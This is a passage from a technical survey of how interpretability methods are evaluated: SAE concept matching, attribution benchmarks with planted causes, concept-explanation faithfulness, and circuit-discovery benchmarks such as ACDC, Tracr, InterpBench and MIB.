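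The best counter-evidence comes from a score that uses human concepts more directly. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, published in June, trained SAEs on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs that people had already labelled, some with attributes of birds, such as a spotted breast, and others with everyday objects. For each label, they looked for the SAE feature that was active on the same photographs, and scored the match as

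F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the photographs on which the feature is active and the label applies, FP those where only the feature is active, and FN those where only the label applies. Since an SAE may split one concept over several features, they also tried combinations of up to three.

These matching scores were clearly lower when the researchers replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. Other common scores failed this check. One, which measures the similarity among images that activate a feature, hardly changed. Another, which compares nearest neighbours before and after the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

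Klotz and colleagues then tested the matches by intervention. They used an image generator to change a single attribute of a bird, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the feature for "spotted" switched on and the feature for "plain" switched off. Their score is

Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in the features matched to the new attribute and Δ_rem the average change in those matched to the old one. It runs up to 2 if every feature responds correctly, and the untrained SAE scored close to zero.

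Fixed labels probably make accidental agreement less likely. In automated interpretability, a language model sees the examples first and can then choose any phrase that fits them. Here people chose the concepts before any SAE existed, so a random feature has to match a concept that wasn't chosen to fit it. Some random features still match, and more do as the number of features grows, so the researchers subtract the untrained SAE's score when they compare SAEs of different sizes.

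A trained SAE is easier to distinguish from an untrained one than from the half-random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built, in which either the encoder or the decoder had learned normally. Klotz and colleagues did not test their scores on half-random SAEs, a random network, or language models. Their results show that, at least for images, agreement with human labels can identify an SAE that has learned nothing.

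The matching score is less useful for choosing among SAEs that have all learned something. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the matching score improved as the number of features grew, while the score on the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. On the photographs of everyday objects, the correlation between the two scores was weak or even negative. Finding something that the annotators didn't label also doesn't raise an SAE's matching score.

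## How highlighting methods fare when the true cause is known

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four of them on a film review that BERT, a Google language model, had classified by sentiment. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth placed it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names couldn't tell from these results whether it did.

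To find out which methods to trust, researchers can plant a cause in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and score each method on whether it highlights that cause. These scores don't depend on where people would look, so they may rank the methods differently from scores based on human agreement.

### Answer keys marked by people

For images, the best-known human-agreement benchmark is the pointing game, which checks only whether a heatmap's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box that people drew around the object. Wang and Wang, who reduced this score to zero by altering a digit classifier, also tested an untrained VGG-16, a standard image classifier. It classified 0.1% of photographs correctly, which is chance for 1,000 classes. They then adjusted the pixels of each photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network gave the right answer, and its accuracy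 rose to 99.96%. GradCAM's heatmaps highlighted the objects precisely for a trained network but looked poor by comparison for this one. Because the untrained network had learned nothing about objects, a low score in the pointing game would not be evidence against GradCAM.

ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, does something similar for text. People mark the words that justify the correct answer, and overlap with those words measures human agreement. ERASER measures faithfulness separately. Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its answer to text x, and r the words that a method highlights. Then

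comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose that a model's confidence is 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 without the highlighted words and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6 (0.9 − 0.3) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.9 − 0.85). This is a good result, because comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low.

Scores based on removal also have faults. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that if either of two features is enough for the answer, removing one changes nothing, so a feature that the model uses looks useless. Wang and Wang found that masking random pixels lowered VGG-16's accuracy faster than masking the pixels that GradCAM ranked highest. This is probably because scattered gaps damage an image more than a compact hole does, so the result is not good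 evidence that a random heatmap is the better explanation. When researchers plant the cause themselves, they know the right answer before they run any attribution method.

### Planted causes in photographs

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a benchmark called BAM by cutting objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasting them into scenes from another. They paired each of ten objects with each of ten scenes a thousand times, and trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. Painting the scene grey left the object classifier at 93% accuracy but cut the scene classifier to 10%, which is chance. Removing the object had the opposite effect. A dog's pixels therefore matter far more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, and a good attribution method should reflect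 this.

BAM has three scores:

- Model contrast is how much more attribution the object receives in the object classifier than in the scene classifier.
- Input dependence is the share of images in which the scene classifier's heatmap gives the pasted object less attribution than the patch of scene it covers.
- Input independence is the share of images in which adding a dog that leaves the output almost unchanged also leaves the attribution there within 10% of its old value.

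GradCAM did well on all three. The plain gradient did poorly on model contrast but well on the other two. Most of the other methods strongly highlighted the useless dog in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim suspect that methods that multiply by the input, such as integrated gradients, are prone to this because the dog is so visible.

BAM also includes a scene classifier whose training images had a dog in every bamboo forest and in no other scene. Zhou and colleagues argue that a classifier could ignore such an object because the background already identifies the scene. Yang and Kim's check partly answers this objection, since accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78% without the dog. But the drop doesn't establish how much of the heatmap should fall on the dog.

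Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by making everything except the planted cause useless. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels by coin flip. Then they altered only the images with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A classifier that ignores the alteration can expect to be right only half the time, so one that reaches 95% must rely on it. For each heatmap they measured

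attribution share = Σ |sᵢ| over the altered region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The share should be close to 1. The best of five methods was SHAP, which estimates each feature's average effect across many combinations of the other features. Its average share was 69%. Since the region covered 40% of the image on average, a heatmap of random noise would have reached about 40%.

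The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that a classifier had relied on the absence of one. SHAP improved as the watermark became more visible, but people need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

### Planted causes in text

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with an attention mechanism, which weights the words before combining them, learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. Researchers often read these weights as explanations. The articles were the only words related to the label, but they received 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text. Over eleven training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%.

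No one would say a review is positive because of the word "the". If the attention had instead gone to words like "delicious", it would have closely matched the words people mark but missed the cause entirely.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two-part classifiers, in which a selector picks the words that a predictor sees, and these did much better. The selectors picked almost only articles. But when only the articles in one half of a review followed the label, the selectors also picked articles from the other half, which didn't help the predictor.

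Bastings and colleagues planted invented tokens in film reviews and Wikipedia comments, with three rules linking the tokens to labels. In the simplest, one token determined the label. In the second, that token counted only if another special token was present. In the third, the label depended on whether "#0" came before or after "#1". Models trained on these texts followed the rules almost perfectly, while models trained only on the original texts scored 50%.

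If a rule used k tokens, a method's score was the share of them among its k highest-ranked tokens. These are the averages over three datasets and three rules, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text in sequence:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
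| LIME | 0.85 | 0.83 |

LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. The plain gradient was the best of these methods on BERT and the worst on the LSTM, where it scored about 0.5 for the rules with two tokens. A method gets that score if it finds one token and misses the other.

Small choices in how a method was applied mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for each word is a vector, or list of numbers, and the table uses the vector's length. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers instead, which lets positive and negative values cancel, the score on BERT fell from 0.98 to 0.42. All the results come from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little, but the differences here are large.

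### Birds built from parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth used computer graphics in *FunnyBirds* (2023) to make removing a feature less disruptive. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which gives 2,592 possible birds, and chose 50 as species. To remove a beak, they rendered the same scene without it, which left no grey hole in the image. They also trained the classifiers on birds with missing parts so that such images would be familiar.

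The answer key is the drop in the classifier's score when one part disappears. If ρ is the rank correlation between these drops and the attribution that each part receives, then

correctness = ½ + ½ρ, averaged over the test images

and a random explanation scores about 0.5. All 24 combinations of network and method were weak on this measure. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods usually find the important areas but can't reliably convey how important each one is. Averaged over correctness and two other properties, integrated gradients was the best of the methods that work with any network. RISE and gradient × input changed places depending on the network.

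This answer key lists only five bird parts, which Hesse and colleagues chose because people think in terms of such parts. If a network relied on the contrast between a beak and a wing, the key would have no entry for it. They also test explanations for coherence, meaning how reasonable they would seem to a person, so this test measures agreement with people without using human raters. ProtoPNet, one of the methods in the HIVE study, explains its answers by matching patches of the image with patches from training images. Of 1,000 matches, only 510 involved the same part of the bird in both images, and Hesse and colleagues consider the rest unlikely to mean anything to people. But the network may really treat a piece of wing and a piece of tail as similar.

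Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extended the design to other kinds of data in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (September 2026). They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then turned the silhouettes into time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point on the outline. They also made three-column tables of numbers. In each case, they built the answer key by changing part of the input and recording how the model's output changed.

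They compared heatmaps with this key in several ways. Similarity adds up the overlap between the two distributions of importance and reaches 1 if they are identical. AUC measures how well the heatmap ranks relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 for guessing. For the silhouettes, the results were:

| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
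| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's activity with its activity on a baseline input, and KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP. LIME ranks first on AUC by a wide margin but last on similarity, where the differences are small and noisy. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its AUC to a preliminary step that divides the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background. LIME then highlights the bird, but often the wrong part of it. Scoring highlights against a box drawn around the bird would also reward this behaviour.

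The winner also changed with the type of data. RISE was best on time series, where KernelSHAP's similarity was only 0.007. On the tables the plain gradient reached 0.98, but the answer key helps to explain that. Each column takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the key lowers one column by one step:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × ∂f/∂xⱼ

The right-hand side is the gradient times a constant, so the plain gradient was bound to do well. Integrated gradients scored 0.64, but it measures a column's contribution over its whole distance from a baseline, and it may have measured that correctly.

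### Whether the rankings reverse

None of these benchmarks scored the same heatmaps against both a planted cause and human marks. Wang and Wang showed directly, using an altered digit classifier, that a human-agreement score can collapse while an explanation stays faithful, but they examined one explanation of a linear model and did not rank methods.

The indirect evidence for a reversal comes mostly from methods that people find attractive. Guided Backprop's maps have sharp outlines, but they changed little in BAM when the object's importance changed, just as they had changed little in the randomisation tests. The plain gradient was among the methods least likely to highlight the irrelevant dog, although its maps are noisy. The SmoothGrad paper presents the method as an improvement on the gradient because its maps are cleaner, and Zhou and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether an accurate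 map should be smooth. In BAM, smoothing improved model contrast but made false positives more common.

GradCAM is a case of agreement. Its heatmaps of trained networks fall neatly on objects, and it also did well throughout BAM.

Rankings also differ between planted causes. The plain gradient ranks above integrated gradients on BAM, integrated gradients ranks first among general-purpose methods on FunnyBirds, and in text the order depends on the network. So if a ranking based on human agreement differs from one planted-cause ranking, that is weak evidence that human judgement is to blame. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before analysing the real model, developers train a similar one on a known cause and check that their chosen method highlights it. This tests whether the cause appears in the heatmap, but not whether a person who wasn't expecting it would notice it.

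### An input with no information of its own

People can understand a model completely and still disagree about what an attribution method should highlight. Suppose one microphone records a speaker and a fan, x₁ = y + d, and another records only the fan, x₂ = d, where y and d are independent. The model f = x₁ − x₂ = y recovers the speaker exactly, but x₂ alone carries no information about y. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, because its only use is to cancel noise in another variable.

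If y = 1 and d = 3, then x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of −3. If we ignore signs, the fan microphone (x₂) gets 43% of the attribution.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues count this as an error, because x₂ has no statistical association with what the model predicts. Their view makes sense if the goal is to learn about the world from the model. A brain researcher who saw a sensor highlighted might conclude that it records the brain activity of interest, when the sensor records only noise that the model subtracts.

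Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth about the process that produced the data from ground truth about the model, and choose the second. By that standard the model uses x₂, because setting it to zero changes the output from 1 to 4. The second microphone also improves accuracy. If y and d both have mean 0 and variance 1, the best linear guess from x₁ alone is x₁/2, with a mean squared error of ½, while using both microphones reduces the error to zero. An engineer would want to know that the model relies on the second microphone, since the fan noise returns to the output if that microphone fails.

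A faithful explanation should therefore include x₂. An answer key that leaves it out encodes a human view of what ought to matter, even if no person ever marked an image or a word. Zhou and colleagues come close to this in their criteria. They reason that relying on features independent of the label can only harm performance, so an accurate model's attribution to those features should fall to zero. That is reasonable for the distractors they planted, which cannot cancel anything, but false for x₂.

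### Concept explanations and the last layer

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, took their known answer from the network itself. They studied methods that describe an image classifier's last internal activation as a mixture of concepts, such as "wheel" or "window", and give each concept an importance for each class. The layer that follows is linear, so its exact workings are simple: each class's score is a weighted sum of the activation's components. Kumar and Ahuja combined the concepts in the same way,

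ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖcₖ

where cₖ is the strength of concept k and αᵢₖ its importance for class i. They then compared the resulting probabilities p̂ᵢ with the model's own probabilities pᵢ:

error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|, averaged over images

The error runs from 0 to 1. In a test of the measures themselves, replacing parts of a perfect explanation with random numbers raised this error, as it should. An earlier measure gave the same perfect score when the importances were random. Another trained a network with a million parameters to predict the model's answer from the explanation. It reproduced the model's top answer 9% of the time from the perfect explanation and 98% of the time from a completely random one, because the network could work out the answer without a correct explanation.

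None of the seven methods tested was faithful. On everyday objects, with five concepts per class, an SAE had the lowest error, 0.195. ICE matched the model's top answer for 98.9% of images but had an error of 0.628, because it got the other probabilities wrong. If a model gives 51% to "leopard" and 49% to "jaguar", an explanation that yields 100% for "leopard" has the right top answer but an error of 0.49, and it doesn't show how close the decision was.

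Kumar and Ahuja did not measure how much people liked the explanations, but two of the methods offer a hint about how appeal to people relates to faithfulness. HU-MCD was designed to produce more understandable concepts than an earlier method, MCD. With five concepts per class, HU-MCD was more faithful, with an error of 0.384 against MCD's 0.426, but MCD became more faithful than HU-MCD as the number of concepts grew.

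### Training a model on human reasons

Developers can also raise human agreement by changing the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, published in July, trained two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, to recognise biased news sentences. Experts had marked the words responsible for the bias, fewer than two per biased sentence on average. In a second version of each model, training also pushed attention towards the marked words:

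loss = classification loss + 0.5 × average of (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the attention to word i, and rᵢ is 1 if the experts marked it and 0 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues measured human agreement by how well three attention-based methods ranked the marked words above the rest, with 0.5 for guessing. They also looked for circuits. They masked the marked words, restored the 30 attention heads with the largest effects, and measured retention, the share of the original gap in predictions between biased and unbiased sentences that returned. The table gives each result before and after the change in training, with human agreement averaged over the three methods:

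| Model | Human agreement | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.534 → 0.516 | 57% → 57% |
| BERT large | 0.563 → 0.506 | 92% → 41% |
| RoBERTa base | 0.535 → 0.571 | 29% → 49% |
| RoBERTa large | 0.525 → 0.565 | 7% → 3% |

Training on human reasons did not reliably increase agreement with them. Agreement and retention both rose in the smaller RoBERTa and both fell in the larger BERT, but in the larger RoBERTa agreement rose while retention fell. Chen and colleagues find no consistent relationship between the two.

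The fall from 92% to 41% also overstates the change, because the gap itself grew. The 30 heads restored 0.015 of the larger BERT's original gap of 0.016. After training on the marked words, they restored more, 0.026, but the gap was 0.063.

Retention measures whether a few attention heads can reproduce a model's behaviour, so a low value doesn't mean the highlighted words are wrong. Retention also depends on the experts' choices, because the researchers masked only the words the experts had marked. If a model recognised bias from something else, such as the rhythm of a sentence, this test would be unlikely to find the heads responsible.

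## Circuits found by researchers and circuits built in as answer keys

Researchers need an answer key to score a method that finds circuits. They can get one by studying a trained model until they understand how it does a task, or by building a known circuit into a model. A circuit found in a trained model may partly reflect what the researchers expected, while a built-in circuit is certainly there but still comes from a person's idea of how to do the task.

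### Scoring ACDC

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described one of the most studied circuits, which GPT-2 Small uses for the indirect-object task of filling in "Mary" in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. It works roughly by elimination. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads then make later heads pay less attention to "John", and name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. But nobody designing a circuit for this task would have included its negative name movers, which make "Mary" less likely.

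Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this circuit and others like it to test ACDC, which automates a search that researchers had been doing by hand. ACDC works backward from the output and tries to remove each connection, or edge, by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from a corrupted prompt. If G is the full model, H the current circuit and H′ the same circuit without the edge, ACDC drops the edge when

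D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

D is the KL divergence, which measures how far a circuit's predictions are from the model's and is zero if they are identical. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues scored the result by counting every edge of the published circuit as right and every other edge as wrong. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already identified. The table gives the AUC over many thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. SP learns which components to keep, and HISP ranks them by gradients. In the Docstring task, the model completes the description of a Python function.

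| What the method tries to preserve | Task | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions (KL) | Docstring | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| | Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| | Indirect object | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| The task's own score | Docstring | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| | Greater-Than | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| | Indirect object | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

ACDC performs best on every task when the goal is to preserve all of the model's predictions. When the goal is to preserve only the task's own score, such as how much higher the model rates "Mary" than "John", ACDC comes last on two tasks and does worse than guessing on one of them.

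A high AUC shows that ACDC agrees with researchers who had used the same kind of patching experiment. If patching gives misleading results, both can be wrong. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the published circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. The indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges, too many for anyone to have checked each with care. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) nevertheless relies on these circuits and calls them "canonical ground-truths".

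Human expectation doesn't explain every disagreement, though. The published circuit includes the negative name movers, which researchers found by hand, and this makes it less intuitive than the automated one. ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds, and missed them completely when it was set to preserve the preference for the right name.

ACDC's best result in the table is an AUC of 0.98, for Docstring. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran the published Docstring circuit by itself, replacing the signals from everything outside it with signals from other prompts. The circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 34% of the time, compared with 99% for the indirect-object circuit. The replaced signals may account for some of the shortfall. But the high AUC means that ACDC found the researchers' circuit, which may leave out much of what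 the model does.

### An agent that repeats published analyses

A list of components is only part of an explanation, because someone still has to work out what each one does. Haklay and colleagues tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on this job. They gave it the components of six circuits, which ranged in size from 8 to 64 attention heads. Two of the circuits were for the indirect-object task, in different models. The others were for comparing years, completing acronyms, naming the colours of objects and tracking which object is in which box.

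The agent studied one component at a time. It proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them, such as activation patching on prompts it had written. It then revised its view. On average, it called its tools about 14 times per component. Afterward, it grouped components that seemed to do the same thing. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one in the original paper, and a match to the correct description counted as a success.

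A model that answered once from a fixed set of results, without choosing any experiments, did about as well as the agent. Scoring only the final answer gives no credit for better research. The matching is also lenient. The Greater-Than circuit has only two groups of components, so an uninformative description would be matched correctly about half the time.

Some of the agent's apparent errors may have been errors in the answer key. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, which attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this behaviour. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is still far more than chance, and the head may behave more consistently on the prompts researchers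 used to label it. Several heads labelled "value fetchers" in the box-tracking circuit also did not consistently behave as described.

Correct answers can be misleading too, because the agent may have been trained on the papers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number and gave their roles. GPT-5 also recalled the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to miss because during the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the paper's terms. For the box-tracking task, Claude did not claim to know the published findings, but it guessed a similar algorithm without running any experiments.

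To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its experimental results:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

On the indirect-object task, accuracy hardly changed at low noise but fell substantially once the noise level α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. At lower noise, the agent may have relied on memory or detected the pattern despite the noise.

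Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the weights that determine where a head looks, and separately the weights that determine what it copies, and averaged the two changes to get a distance between heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

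s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

which is close to 1 if the groups are distinct and negative if heads are closer to another group than to their own.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
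| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups beat random ones on all five tasks, and on four of the tasks, the agent's groupings tended to score higher when they were more like the experts'. This is good evidence that the published groupings reflect something in the models and aren't just explanations that people found convincing. These groupings are still far from perfect, since a score of 0.02 means that heads are hardly closer to their own group than to the next nearest one.

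However, the swap test checks only the groups, not their descriptions. Exchanging the labels "name mover" and "duplicate token" would not change the score. The test can replace human judgement about which heads belong together, but not about what they do.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Researchers can avoid mistakes in the answer key by writing the circuit themselves. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

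```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the first line's values over the selected positions, which gives 1, ½, ⅓, ½.

Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations and computes each variable's possible values. It then translates each operation into a piece of the network. A step that handles each position separately, like the first line, becomes an MLP layer, and a step that moves information between positions becomes an attention head. Tracr assigns these pieces to layers, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and writes out the weights. In this example the residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for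 the answer.

The resulting network has an exact answer key, but it doesn't look like a trained network, because most of its weights are zero and each variable is stored in its own place. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover programs from compiled weights, which nobody can do for an ordinary language model. The model recovered the exact program more than 30% of the time, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original.

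Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix, and penalised any difference between a layer's output and the original. The "x" counter still worked with 6 dimensions. A program that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original. The compiled network had used a separate dimension for each position a number could be sorted into, while the compressed network appeared to use a single dimension, with larger values for later positions. Training had changed the mechanism despite the tight restrictions, so the answer key was no longer exact.

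### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train an ordinary-looking network and force it to keep the planted circuit. They assign each step of the circuit to a component of the network, and swap in activations from other inputs while it trains. The training loss has three parts:

loss = L_behaviour + L_match + w × L_strict

- L_behaviour penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes.
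- L_match penalises the network if a swap in one of the assigned components changes its output differently from the same swap in the planted circuit.
- L_strict penalises any change in the output when the swap is in a component outside the circuit.

Without L_strict, the assigned components can pass every test even when other components also do part of the computation. Training continues until the network passes 100% of both kinds of swap test on data held back from training.

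InterpBench contains 86 such networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do. On the 16 main networks, ACDC was clearly better than SP, which earlier comparisons on circuits found by researchers had not been able to show. It was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, a much cheaper method. EAP, or edge attribution patching, estimates an edge's effect without removing it:

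effect ≈ (normal activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the task score

EAP-IG averages the gradient over a path between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that SP and plain EAP may have done worse because the networks had very small gradients, possibly from being trained to perfection. When they set components to zero instead of swapping in values from another input, some components outside the planted circuits also affected the output. They note that this may mean the circuits used as the answer key are "not entirely true", though researchers widely consider setting components to zero an unreliable test.

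### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combine a planted circuit with tests on ordinary language models. Only one of their five models has a known circuit, for the indirect-object task. They score a method on that model by AUC, as Conmy and colleagues did. On the others, they measure the faithfulness f(C) of a circuit C by the same kind of ratio as Asiaee's recovery score. It is 1 if the circuit by itself prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything replaced. Since f depends on a circuit's size, they calculate it at ten sizes and combine the results:

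CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here k is the share of edges in the circuit, and lower is better. CMD penalises a circuit for performing better than the model as well as for performing worse, so leaving out something like the negative name movers costs points. These are some of the results for the indirect-object task:

| Method | Planted circuit (AUC, higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (CMD, lower is better) |
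|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, signals from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average signals | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching has the best faithfulness score on GPT-2 Small but does worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests edges one at a time although edges may work together. The two columns also come from different models, and one planted circuit is not enough to settle which column is a better guide to ordinary models.

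The two versions of EAP show that the faithfulness score, CMD, is biased. They perform similarly on the planted circuit, but on GPT-2 Small the version that uses average signals scores almost ten times worse. CMD replaces signals with those from another prompt, so it gives better scores to methods that make the same replacement when searching for a circuit.

Rankings also change between studies. EAP-IG did best overall in MIB, but the main comparison did not include ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the two methods at matched circuit sizes on models with more than 160 million parameters. ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept only 2–15%. The paper notes that EAP-IG ranks edges separately, so the top ones may not connect into a working circuit.

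A second part of MIB relies on human expectations more explicitly. Methods have to find where a model stores a variable that researchers think it uses. For addition, the variable is the 1 that people carry. If a method has found it in "17 + 25", replacing it with the value from "30 + 47", where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS, which learns directions in the activations to fit the proposed variable, produced the expected change in at most 65% of cases on Llama 3.1 and 35% on Gemma 2. When the variable was the answer to a multiple-choice science question, DAS reached 99% on Llama.

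The low scores on addition could mean that DAS is weak or that the models don't carry the 1. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a model's concepts may not correspond to a person's, and Lindsey and colleagues had already found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a way people would not have guessed. MIB's finding that SAE features were no better than raw neurons is similarly ambiguous. The SAEs did not isolate the variables researchers had proposed, but they may have isolated others.

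### Planted circuits are human designs

All of these planted circuits come from instructions that a person can read. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs in InterpBench, but in the same small language, so they are just as readable. The one InterpBench circuit that doesn't come from Tracr is a simplified version of the circuit researchers had proposed for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, so a human interpretation of one model serves as the ground truth in another. The simplified version keeps the duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads but leaves out the negative name movers.

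A planted circuit still tests more than human agreement, because the network really uses it, and a method that returned a different circuit would score lower even if people found that circuit more appealing. The bias is in which mechanisms get tested, as with Jonas and Kording's chip. A method that finds only mechanisms people can describe in a few lines of code could get a perfect score.

If training rarely produces any other kind, the bias matters little. The sorting program is slight evidence that training tends to depart from the design, though its new way of storing positions was as easy to describe as the old one. In ordinary models, other components often take over when researchers remove one. InterpBench lacks these backups because L_strict trains every component outside the circuit to have no effect, so testing on it would not show whether a method handles them badly. Compiled models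 are simpler still. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they contain only the components the program needs.

Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models "a minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues go further and argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will not be faithful on large models. This is too strong, since a method can fail on a planted circuit because of a setting that suits ordinary models better. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did poorly on two Tracr programs when they replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly when they replaced them with zeros. For language models, they preferred corrupted prompts.

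### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

If every answer key has human fingerprints on it, researchers could do without one and simply choose the circuit with the highest faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues tested whether this works. For an intact model M and a circuit S, they define faithfulness as

F(S) = −average of D(p_M ‖ p_S)

where p_M and p_S are the predictions of the model and of the circuit, and D is again the KL divergence. To get p_S, they replace every signal outside the circuit. The replacements can come from other prompts (resampling), or they can be averages or zeros.

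Their standard for whether a circuit is any good is simpler:

Q(S) = share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model

For Greater-Than, Q instead counts the years that are late enough. Q always uses resampling. A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

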